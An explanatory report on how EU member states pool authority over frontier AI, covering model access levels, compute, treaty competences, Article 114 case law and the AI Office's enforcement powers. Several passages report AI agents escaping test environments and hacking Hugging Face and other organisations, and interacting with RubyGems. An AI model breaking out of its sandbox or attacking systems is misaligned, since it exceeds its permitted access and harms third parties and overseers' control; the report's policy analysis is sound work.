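# Pooling national authority over frontier AI: model access, compute and the legal bases for joint control

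## What does it mean to pool national authority over frontier AI?

General-purpose AI models are programs that can competently perform many different tasks, from writing software to answering chemistry questions. The most capable ones at any given time are called frontier models. A small number of companies build them, and the leading ones are in the United States. Training and running these models both take large amounts of compute, meaning chips, data centres and processing time. Governments want to use the models, for instance to find flaws in their own software before an attacker does, and to limit the damage that others could do with them.

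Most governments can do little to control frontier AI alone. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses the term "AI middle-power" for a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer. Such a state cannot regulate a model when it is created. It can only use its market, regional influence and regulatory activity later, to influence how companies deploy models and what they have to demonstrate about them.

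States pool a power when they exercise it through a common institution instead of separately. This can give them more leverage, since a developer that could accept losing one national market may be less willing to lose twenty-seven. However, Leicht, whose argument the same paper summarises, holds that domestic regulation by middle powers was always a marginal constraint on frontier development and is now counterproductive, and that the urge towards sovereignty is a mistaken reflex. If that is right, combining many weak powers will not produce a strong one. The objection has less force against states that pool in order to buy or negotiate, since they can get something from a developer without constraining it.

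States can pool legal power over models, access to models, or compute. Legal power lets them make and enforce rules, such as a duty to test a model before selling it and a fine for failing to. Access is a permission, usually the developer's to give. Compute is equipment that a state owns or rents. It matters which of these the states pool, because a state can easily have one without the others. A regulator may have the power to fine a developer but no machine large enough to run the developer's model, and a ministry with a supercomputer may have no frontier model to run on it. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by an independent group of experts, treats guaranteed access to frontier AI as the goal and sees two routes to it, securing access to foreign models or developing European ones. It concentrates on foreign models because a successful European frontier project would cost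 so much.

### Using a model, testing it and holding a copy

One kind of access is user access, which is permission to use a model for one's own work. The user normally sends requests to a model on servers the developer controls, with the developer's safeguards switched on. The developer or its home government can end this access. In June 2026 the US company Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all users after a US export control directive, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained access to Mythos 5 three months later than selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

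Evaluator access is permission to test a model for its capabilities and risks. An evaluator who has only the commercial product learns rather little, because its guardrails can hide what the model is able to do and limits on the number of requests can prevent statistically meaningful results. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, therefore sort evaluator access by depth:

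- Black-box access allows the evaluator to query the model before release and read its outputs. It can include a "helpful-only" version, which has not gone through the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and the option of turning off the filters around the model.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and the ability to train it further on the evaluator's own data.
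- White-box access opens up all of the internal activity and the training signals, and lets the evaluator change the objective of that further training.

Evaluators need information (what the training data contained, what the company's own tests found) and time as well as depth of access. Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise external evaluators "appropriate" access, and the code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

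Possessing a model's weights is different from having access to the model. The weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model without the developer's help, and ordering the developer to shut the model down would not stop that copy. Even white-box evaluation does not require handing over the weights. The evaluator can work through an interface or at the developer's premises while the weights stay on the developer's servers. This separation needs safeguards, because an evaluator who sees activations and training signals can more easily reverse engineer the model, possibly recovering the weights themselves.

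A right to one of these does not include a right to the others, because each meets a different need and poses a different risk to the developer. A hospital or cyber-defence team with user access is not entitled to see the model without its filters. An evaluator may be given this "helpful-only" version, but only for testing, and Charnock and colleagues worry that it could be misused to help with a cyberattack. A state that holds the weights can run the model, but does not learn from them what the training data or the developer's internal test results were. A group of governments therefore needs to specify the kind of access it wants. If a joint agency negotiates the use of a model to protect hospitals, it does not gain the right to inspect the model, let alone to order it off the market.

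### Four degrees of pooling

The lightest degree of pooling is coordination, in which governments exchange information and try to align their actions, but each still decides for itself. In multilateral export control regimes, for example, participating governments agree by consensus which goods need a licence, and each applies the list through its own law. The German Marshall Fund considers these regimes unsuited to frontier AI because their many members must reach consensus and the lists are updated too slowly to keep up with the technology.

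Joint purchase or shared infrastructure goes further, because it involves spending money or sharing machines. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed in June, would let the Commission buy cloud services on behalf of public authorities in the member states. Interested states could also lend each other idle data-centre capacity through a federation called EuroCloud.

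With binding common decisions, a state has to follow rules even if it voted against them. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, works this way in all 27 member states. Exclusive common authority also removes a state's power to set its own policy. In monetary policy, for example, no euro area country may set its own interest rate.

Proposals outside the EU cover the same range. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines two of them. One is an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would harmonise and monitor national rules. The other is a project in which the United States and its allies would jointly carry out frontier training runs. The agency would need authority but hardly any compute, while the allied project would need an enormous amount of compute but could let its members keep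 their own AI laws. In both cases, the incentive to join is access to advanced chips.

Announcements of joint ventures between governments can obscure the difference between pooling a power and pooling a capacity. On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, together with the Commission, launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes it as combining public compute with private investment to create a research laboratory. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, the seven states are studying whether to reserve 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running day and night. Private partners have announced €800 million over the same period, part of it in computing time and engineering support instead of cash. Telecompaper's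 *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

Despite its size, EFAI transfers no legal authority over AI. States will join its public consortium through their own national procedures, and a state that contributes processor hours can pass, enforce or repeal the same AI laws as before. The state does give up some control over those hours, because the laboratory will choose the projects and divide the computing time among them, but this is only control over equipment. States could also do the reverse and let a common regulator make the final decision on which models companies may sell, without sharing any chips.

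### Why the European Union is the main case

Most international organisations are intergovernmental, meaning they depend on the continuing agreement of each participating government. A government that dislikes a decision can usually withhold its consent or decline to turn the decision into national law. Much of the EU is instead supranational, which means its institutions can bind a member state to a decision it did not consent to. An EU regulation applies uniformly and immediately in every member state, and the Court of Justice can review whether the institutions had the power to adopt it. The EU already uses supranational authority over frontier AI, since the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models centrally under the AI Act. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that EU heads of government held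 their first in-depth discussion of AI only in November 2026, in Dublin, and plan to return to it in February 2027.

The EU, however, is not a state and cannot decide its own powers. Under the principle of conferral in Article 5 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020), or TEU, the EU may act only within the competences (legal powers to act in a field) that the member states have given it in the treaties. All other competences stay with the member states. Article 5 also limits how the EU uses the competences it has. Under subsidiarity, where the EU does not have exclusive competence, it may act only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the objective themselves and the EU can achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the action. Under proportionality, the content and form of the action must not go beyond what the treaties' objectives require.

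Frontier AI easily passes the subsidiarity test, at least on paper, since a single model reaches users in every member state at once. The test has also been mild in practice. National parliaments have eight weeks to object to a draft, and if the objections add up to a third of their votes, the proposing institution has to review it. The European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity* counts three such "yellow cards". After one of them, in 2012, the Commission withdrew its proposal on collective action rights while denying any breach. It kept its proposals after the other two. A 2021 Parliament working paper found that the Court of Justice had never struck down a measure for breaching subsidiarity. That could change, because in August 2024 the French National Assembly brought the first subsidiarity action by a national parliament, against an asylum regulation. Still, conferral is more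 likely than subsidiarity to limit the EU's power over AI.

### Which competence, and where AI fits

Articles 2 to 6 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), or TFEU, set out competences of several strengths.

| Kind of competence | Who may act | Fields close to frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive (Article 3) | Only the EU may legislate, unless it empowers the states or they are implementing its acts | Trade policy, competition rules for the internal market |
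| Shared (Article 4) | Both, but the states only as far as the EU has not acted | Internal market, consumer protection, energy |
| Research, technological development and space (Article 4(3)) | Both at the same time | Joint research programmes |
| Supporting (Article 6) | The states; the EU may support, coordinate or supplement | Industry, education, civil protection |

When the EU legislates in a field of shared competence, member states can no longer legislate on the matters its rules cover unless the EU decides to stop exercising its competence there. A field can therefore gradually become exclusive to the EU in practice without any change to the treaties. Under Article 3(2), only the EU may conclude an international agreement that could affect common EU rules or alter their scope, so member states that have adopted common rules on AI also lose some of their freedom to sign AI treaties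 with others.

In research, by contrast, the EU can define and run its own programmes, but the treaty expressly prevents this from stopping member states from running theirs. France or Poland could still fund a rival to a European AI laboratory, however large it grew. The EU's research powers are therefore well suited to pooling capacity but a poor basis for exclusive control. Its supporting competence is weaker still, because binding acts adopted under it cannot harmonise national laws by replacing or aligning them.

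Neither these lists nor any other article of the treaties mentions artificial intelligence. The member states last changed the treaties in 2009, and Marusvić, in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, observes that they do not expressly give the EU competence over digital matters, including AI. *The Good, the Bad, or the Ugly?*, an article on EU rules for digital finance, identifies the same gap. Every EU measure on AI therefore needs a legal basis, a treaty article that authorises it, whose stated purpose is something other than AI. The AI Act is based mainly on Article 114 TFEU, which lets the EU harmonise national laws for the internal market. Marusvić calls this a functional competence, meaning that it has no subject matter of its own and can cover almost any subject with a real link to the market. This flexibility contributes to complaints of "competence creep",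 the suspicion that the EU is gradually acquiring powers it was never given.

The European Commission uses two legal bases for its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. It relies on Article 114 for the rules on data-centre permits and public purchasing of cloud services, arguing that differences between national rules obstruct the internal market. For the measures to expand computing capacity, it uses Article 173(3), on industrial competitiveness, arguing that Europe has too little capacity and that this holds back its industry. Neither article would cover the whole proposal. Article 173 could not support the harmonised rules because industry is a supporting competence, and the money and programmes for new capacity fit awkwardly under Article 114, which is about removing differences between national laws.

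### When a state can lose a vote

The legal basis also fixes the voting procedure in the Council, where ministers of the member states meet. The Council adopts about 80% of EU legislation by qualified majority, according to the Council of the European Union's *How does the Council vote?*. A proposal passes under this method if at least 55% of the member states (15 of the 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population, vote for it. Blocking a proposal takes at least four states, whatever their size, according to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*. Germany, France and Italy therefore could not block an AI regulation without a fourth government.

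Unanimity is still required for matters that the member states consider sensitive, including foreign and security policy, the EU's long-term budget and the harmonisation of indirect taxes. Each government has a veto in these areas, and the EU works much more like an ordinary international organisation. An abstention counts as a vote against under qualified majority but does not block a decision under unanimity. A rule on the sale of frontier AI models based on Article 114 can pass by qualified majority despite the objections of several governments. But if those governments treat access to the models as a question of foreign and security policy, any one of them can normally stop a common decision.

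## Which powers over AI models has the EU already taken over?

The EU has completely taken over one power over frontier AI, the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 88 of the Act gives this power exclusively to the European Commission, which exercises it through the AI Office. A French or Polish regulator therefore cannot investigate or fine OpenAI for breaking these rules, or declare OpenAI's model compliant. The regulator can only ask the Commission to act.

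The Commission's original 2021 proposal mainly covered AI systems, meaning finished applications such as a program that sorts CVs, and graded them by the risk of their use. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that a model that can do almost anything does not fit easily into such a scheme. Lawmakers wrote separate rules for models after the success of ChatGPT. These rules were among the most disputed parts of the final negotiations, which ended in December 2023 after a 36-hour session.

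### What providers must do without being asked

The Act's duties fall on a model's provider, the company that develops it and places it on the EU market. Every provider must document its model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before it starts selling, so that the AI Office has a contact.

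Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also classify a model on its own initiative, but outsiders can only estimate how much compute a company has used, so the Commission will usually have to hear from the provider first.

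Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must then:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that could come from its development, sale or use;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

The Act does not specify how many tests are enough or when a risk is low enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in much of this detail. Signing the code is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance some other way. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code, Elon Musk's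 AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

The code also requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators and send any reports from them to the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The AI Office can therefore learn something about a model without testing it, although the provider normally chooses the evaluators.

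### How the Commission can move from a question to a recall

The Commission can open an inquiry on its own initiative, but several groups can also prompt one. One is the scientific panel, 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June 2026. Under Article 90, the panel can send a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Companies that build products on someone else's model can file a complaint about its provider, and a provider's employees can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool. Members of the public have no equivalent channel. The general complaints tool does not cover the duties of model providers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

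The Commission usually starts with a request for information under Article 91. It can demand the documentation the provider had to draw up and any further information it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the panel. It must first consult the AI Board, on which every member state has a representative, but the board cannot veto the evaluation. The Commission may appoint outside experts and can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The article does not mention handing over the weights. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026 sets out how providers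 must grant this access and how the Commission selects its experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its documentation duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined under Article 101. The provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding instead of taking further action.

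Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must let the provider see the file and respond to its preliminary findings. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### AI systems remain mostly a national matter

The AI Office has much less authority over AI systems than over models. The original Act let it supervise a system only if the same company had developed both the system and the model inside it. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, extended this authority to systems whose model comes from another company in the same group, and to systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.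 Mondaq describes the Office's competence under Article 75(1) as exclusive.

| What is supervised | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| Systems from the same company or group as the model inside them | AI Office |
| Systems built into very large online platforms or search engines | AI Office |
| Other AI systems | National authorities |
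| AI use by the EU's own institutions | European Data Protection Supervisor |

The AI Office supervises both OpenAI's models and ChatGPT, the application OpenAI built on them. If a recruitment firm uses one of these models to build a tool that ranks candidates, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the tool.

National authorities have not begun much of their work, because the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products such as machinery. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay does not directly affect the Commission's powers over models under Articles 91 to 93. Since 2 December 2026, the Omnibus has also banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. National authorities and the AI Office enforce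 this ban together, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### If a provider refuses a test

Suppose a US company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion sells customers across the EU a model with systemic risk. Its answers to an information request are vague about the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The AI Office consults the AI Board and then demands access to test the model, but the company refuses.

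The Commission can fine the company for the refusal itself, without showing that the model is dangerous. It must show only that the company intentionally or negligently failed to give access that the Commission had properly requested. The fine could be as much as €600 million. National courts and authorities would help to collect it, because Article 299 TFEU makes such Commission decisions enforceable in every member state, but this works only if the company has assets or income in the EU.

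The Commission's powers over the model itself are less clear. It can require measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern", and the company may have prevented that evaluation by refusing access. The AI Office could still test the commercial product as an ordinary customer, but the model's guardrails would restrict its tests. Article 93 sets no such condition for restricting or withdrawing a model. It requires only that the step be necessary and appropriate. On a plain reading, the Commission could therefore tell the company to stop selling a model it will not let anyone test. The company would probably argue in court that this is disproportionate, and no court has yet ruled on the point.

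The Commission could not obtain the model by force. Articles 91 to 93 do not let it search the company's offices, seize the weights or run the test on the company's servers without the company's cooperation. To have the model withdrawn, it would also have to address a demand to the company, with fines as the sanction. That demand would apply only to the EU market, so the company could keep running the model in the United States. A recall would not reach copies of the weights that people had already downloaded.

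A provider may still worry more about losing the market than about the fine. Edwin Weijdema, a field technology chief at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system until it complies could be more disruptive than a one-time penalty. But Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a provider can get around such an order by saying it has shut down the model in question and is now using a different one.

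### If the model is never on the EU market

The Commission's powers are much less certain before a model goes on sale. The Act applies to companies that place models on the EU market, wherever they are established, and it excludes research, testing and development before that point. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", which the Act defines as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. A model that breaks out of a simulated environment does not really fit that definition.

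This became a practical problem in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. The Commission says a provider's duties last from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier also said the law applies from the testing phase if a provider loses control in a way that affects the internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, argue that current rules do not cover research, testing or development. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there is no clear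 consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around placing products on the market.

The text gives the Commission some support. Article 55 refers to risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use, and a provider must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will reach the compute threshold, which can be well before release. These provisions would make little sense if a provider had no duties until release. This argument is strongest for a model that the company later sells in the EU, because the company is then clearly a provider and the Commission can ask what it did during development. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports a similar theory from people familiar with the matter, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

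The argument is much weaker for a company that never sells the model in the EU, such as one that uses it only in its own laboratory in California. Such a company would hardly count as the model's provider under the Act, even if an agent running on the model attacked a European hospital. Because the model was never on the EU market, the Commission could not withdraw it and would have to rely on other laws, such as those on cybersecurity, or ask the US government to act.

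### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The model rules have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq to 29 August. In one set, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, external evaluation and how they monitor models in use. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

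These requests seem to have been legally binding, as Mondaq describes them, although Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules for AI systems, a company may leave a simple request unanswered and can be fined only for a false or misleading reply. The rules for models do not treat simple requests differently, and Article 101 lists failure to comply with an information request as a ground for a fine.

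The Commission then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), summarising Euronews reporting, says that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November it asked for more information, including the number of incidents, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

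In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had not penalized either company or announced that it had used its power to demand access to a model.

Four months is not long for an investigation of this kind, but the Commission also has political reasons to hesitate. Most providers are American, and President Trump has accused the EU of targeting US firms with its technology laws. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI warned before August that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

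### Does supervision depend on the companies?

Legally, the member states have pooled this power about as far as they can. A national government can neither protect a provider from a fine over a model it considers harmless nor use the model rules to pull one it considers dangerous from the market. The Commission makes these decisions for ordinary commercial models, though national security remains outside the Act.

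Critics often object that this authority means little because the AI Office sees only what companies choose to show it, and in May 2026 this was largely true. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* described EU regulators as dependent on companies volunteering access. OpenAI had offered the Commission a model, but Anthropic had not, even though the EU had already passed its law. The British AI Security Institute had already tested Anthropic's Mythos model, although the United Kingdom has no comparable law, so a regulator can evidently get access without the power to compel it.

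Since August, a company that refuses access risks a large fine. This answers the objection when the AI Office already knows what to ask for, but it does less to help the Office discover problems. Companies can easily evade a duty to report if nobody else knows what happened. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the July incidents themselves, shortly before making them public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. But according to Soares, OpenAI did not file a required report on an earlier incident, in May, when its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

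Tax offices also start from what taxpayers declare, but they employ auditors to check it. The AI Office has few people who could do similar checks. In June, Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Commission announced 38 more staff at the end of July, yet The New Indian Express put the total at about 125 in October, so the figures probably count different groups. The campaign group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030.

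The EU is also short of outside testers. In its action plan, the Commission acknowledges that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. It plans to support an EU evaluation capacity in 2027, which would test models for cyber and other systemic risks and help the AI Office with its supervision. The AI Office would then have an alternative to foreign evaluators, but it would still need the providers' cooperation, or a formal demand under Article 92, to see more than the commercial product. In an open letter to EU leaders, Pour Demain and other groups ask for the ability to verify companies' claims about compute use and evaluation results, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

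The AI Office is currently short of the staff and testers it needs to check what it is told, as the objection says, but this does not show that the pooling is only nominal. The shortage matters more because the AI Office's power is exclusive. If it overlooks a dangerous model, no national regulator can open a case in its place, even one with better testers.

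## How far does the EU's internal market power reach?

The EU has used Article 114 TFEU, its power to harmonise national laws for the internal market, to regulate cigarettes, roaming charges, seal products, firearms and now AI. The article does not cover tax, the free movement of people or employees' rights, and the EU cannot use it where a more specific treaty article applies.

Article 114 has few exclusions and no national veto, so it is the natural starting point for governments that want strong common rules for frontier models. But it is a power to adopt rules that make the internal market work better, and a rule can make AI safer without doing that.

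### What a measure has to show

The modern test for the EU's internal market power comes from a case the EU lost. In 1998 the EU adopted a directive banning almost all advertising and sponsorship of tobacco products, and Germany asked the Court of Justice to annul it. Germany argued that there was hardly any cross-border trade to protect, since far fewer than 5% of magazines went to other member states, and posters, parasols and ashtrays almost never crossed borders. Advertising at the point of sale, which the directive still allowed, made up only 2% of the industry's advertising spending, so in Germany's view the directive abolished the trade it was supposed to help. The EU institutions replied that companies often planned their campaigns centrally.

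The Court of Justice (2000) annulled the directive. It held that the article, then numbered 100a, gives the EU no general power to regulate the internal market, because such a power would contradict the article's wording and the principle of conferral. This was the first time the Court had annulled a directive for exceeding the power to harmonise national laws, according to *Case C-380/03, Federal Republic of Germany v. European Parliament and Council* (2007), a commentary on a later tobacco case.

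A measure under Article 114 must satisfy these conditions:

- National rules differ, or are likely to differ in future.
- The differences obstruct free movement, or would probably do so, or they appreciably distort competition.
- The measure is designed to remove or prevent that problem and actually helps to do so.

It must also be proportionate, like any EU measure, though the Court gives the legislature wide discretion on technically complex questions.

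The tobacco directive failed mainly on the last of the listed conditions. Banning cigarette advertisements on parasols does not make it easier to sell parasols in another country. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Advocate General Fennelly, who advised the Court on the case, had likewise argued that the ban as a whole removed no barrier to trade and did not equalise the conditions of competition. The directive also did not guarantee that products complying with it could circulate freely, and it let member states add stricter rules.

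According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Annulment of the Tobacco Advertising Directive*, the Court accepted that the EU could adopt a narrower ban on tobacco advertising, covering magazines, newspapers and sports events, because national rules on these clearly affected the market. The EU adopted such a ban in 2003. The Court upheld it in 2006 and added that a measure can be valid even if some of the situations it covers have no cross-border element. A rule for AI models could therefore also apply to a model that a Portuguese company sells only in Portugal.

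For AI, the most important part of the test is that the EU may act before obstacles arise, provided they are likely. The Court relaxed the burden of proof further in 2015, in a case that Inuit groups brought against an EU ban on seal products. Marusvić explains that a measure's preamble need only describe the general situation that led to it, without identifying which states' laws cause the problem or how many there are.

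The AI Act's preamble states that certain member states "have already explored the adoption of national rules" and that diverging rules could fragment the market. Marusvić infers that the Act relies on preventing obstacles to trade rather than on removing distortions of competition, because the states had only been considering such rules.

Differing national rules could create obstacles to trade. Suppose France required an independent safety test before a company could sell a frontier model, while Germany required the company to insure itself against damage. The company would have to meet both requirements or withhold the model from one country. A single EU rule would remove the obstacle, provided that a model complying with it could be sold in both countries.

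The Court has also accepted quite intrusive measures based on predictions about national law. In 2007 the EU capped what mobile operators could charge for calls made abroad, initially at €0.49 a minute before VAT. Vodafone and other operators argued that there were no national price caps for the EU to harmonise. The Court upheld the caps in 2010, reasoning that high prices and public pressure made states likely to act, and to do so in different ways. It also took into account that the caps were temporary. The EU could probably also regulate the terms, including the price, on which a developer sells access to its model if national governments were about to intervene.

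### Can a market power be used to ban something?

Public safety can be the main reason for a measure under Article 114. Even in the case the EU lost, the Court said that public health may be decisive in the legislature's choices, as long as the measure also meets the market conditions. Article 114 also requires the Commission to aim for a high level of protection in its proposals on health, safety, the environment or consumers.

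British American Tobacco tested the reach of the EU's internal market power in 2002, when it challenged a directive that limited cigarettes' tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide yields, required larger health warnings and banned descriptions such as "light". Cigarettes yielding more than 10 milligrams of tar could no longer be sold anywhere in the EU. The Court upheld the directive because national rules on cigarettes differed and cigarettes that met the new limits could circulate freely.

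The same directive applied the limits to cigarettes that companies made in the EU only for export. The Court accepted this as an internal market rule because it helped stop people from smuggling the cigarettes back in and undermining the limits. An AI company might likewise train a model in the EU and offer it only elsewhere. People could bring copies of its weights back far more easily than cigarettes, so the EU would have an argument for regulating such a model before anyone sold it in Europe. The argument would be weaker for a model that stayed on the laboratory's secured servers.

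The EU can even prohibit a product. In 2004 the Court upheld a ban on most tobacco for oral use, including the snus sold by Swedish Match. It held that measures under Article 114 may require states to authorise a product, attach conditions to its sale, or prohibit it provisionally or permanently. This is hard to reconcile with the ruling on advertising, since a ban on selling snus does not make snus easier to trade. The Court found it enough that states had already adopted differing restrictions, which the EU could replace with a uniform one.

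The EU can also tighten a law after that law has removed the original differences between national rules. In 2017, after terrorist attacks, the EU adopted a directive that tightened its rules on civilian firearms and banned some semi-automatic weapons. The Czech Republic challenged the directive, arguing that its real purpose was to fight crime and terrorism, but the Court upheld it in 2019. Once the EU has harmonised a field, it may adapt its rules to new circumstances and knowledge, and the Court judges the amendment together with the law it amends.

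The AI Act already prevents member states from adding many rules of their own for general-purpose models, so the EU could hardly justify a future amendment by pointing to diverging national laws. If it had to show such divergence, it would lose the power to update its rules because it had succeeded in making them uniform. The firearms judgment avoids this result, but it is less useful for regulating activities that the AI Act leaves alone, such as research on a model that nobody places on the market.

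### What kind of institution can exercise the power?

Member states that want to pool authority over AI may also want a new body to exercise it. On 2 May 2006 the Court gave two judgments that show how far Article 114 allows for such a body.

In one case, the United Kingdom argued that setting up ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to give advice did not harmonise any national laws. The Court disagreed, holding that the legislature may create a body under Article 114 to help carry out harmonisation, so long as the body's tasks are closely linked to the laws being harmonised. On this reasoning, the EU could set up an agency that tests models for the AI Act or advises national authorities on how to apply it.

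The other judgment concerned the European Cooperative Society, a legal form that the Council had created under the treaty's reserve power. That power covers cases in which no other article provides the necessary powers, and using it requires unanimity. The European Parliament argued that the Council should have used the internal market article. The Court sided with the Council because the regulation left the national forms of cooperative unchanged and added another. Using the internal market article to create a new legal form for a joint European AI laboratory would face the same objection, because the new form would not make any national laws more alike.

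The 1958 judgment in *Meroni* limits how much power a new body can have. The High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, had let two private bodies run a scheme that shared the extra cost of imported scrap metal among the firms that used scrap. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, contested what it had to pay. The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if a court can check their use against objective criteria. It may not delegate discretion so wide that the recipient makes policy, because this would shift responsibility away from the institutions the treaties gave it to.

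The Court applied this limit more generously in 2014, when it rejected a challenge by the United Kingdom to the European Securities and Markets Authority's (ESMA) power to restrict short selling. Short selling usually means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. ESMA could ban such trades directly, overriding national decisions. The Advocate General thought Article 114 could not support this power because ESMA was replacing national decisions instead of aligning national laws. The Court held that a measure under Article 114 can allow an agency to take binding decisions that affect individual firms, and that ESMA's discretion was narrow enough to satisfy *Meroni*. ESMA could act only if a threat to financial markets or stability had cross-border implications and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It also had to consult the EU's systemic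 risk board and review each ban at least every three months.

The Court still relied on *Meroni* in 2024, in litigation over the failed Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, had drawn up the plan for winding down the bank, but the Court held that the plan became binding only through the Commission's endorsement.

The AI Office avoids this problem because it is part of the Commission, an institution established by the treaties. The EU can therefore give it more room for judgment than it could give a separate agency. If supervision moved to an independent AI regulator, as some critics would prefer, either the law would need much tighter criteria for deciding, say, when a systemic risk justifies a recall, or the Commission would have to confirm the regulator's decisions.

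The Commission also faces limits on how it uses delegated power. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set the fees Meta and TikTok had to pay for supervision under the Digital Services Act, according to EMR's *Recent Rulings from the CJEU and the ECtHR Impacting Media Services* (2026). The Commission had set out its method for counting users in those decisions, but because the method was essential to the fee, it should have been adopted in a delegated act, a general rule that supplements the law. The court temporarily kept the fees in place. A company could challenge a future AI licensing decision on similar grounds if the Commission had invented an essential criterion when deciding its case.

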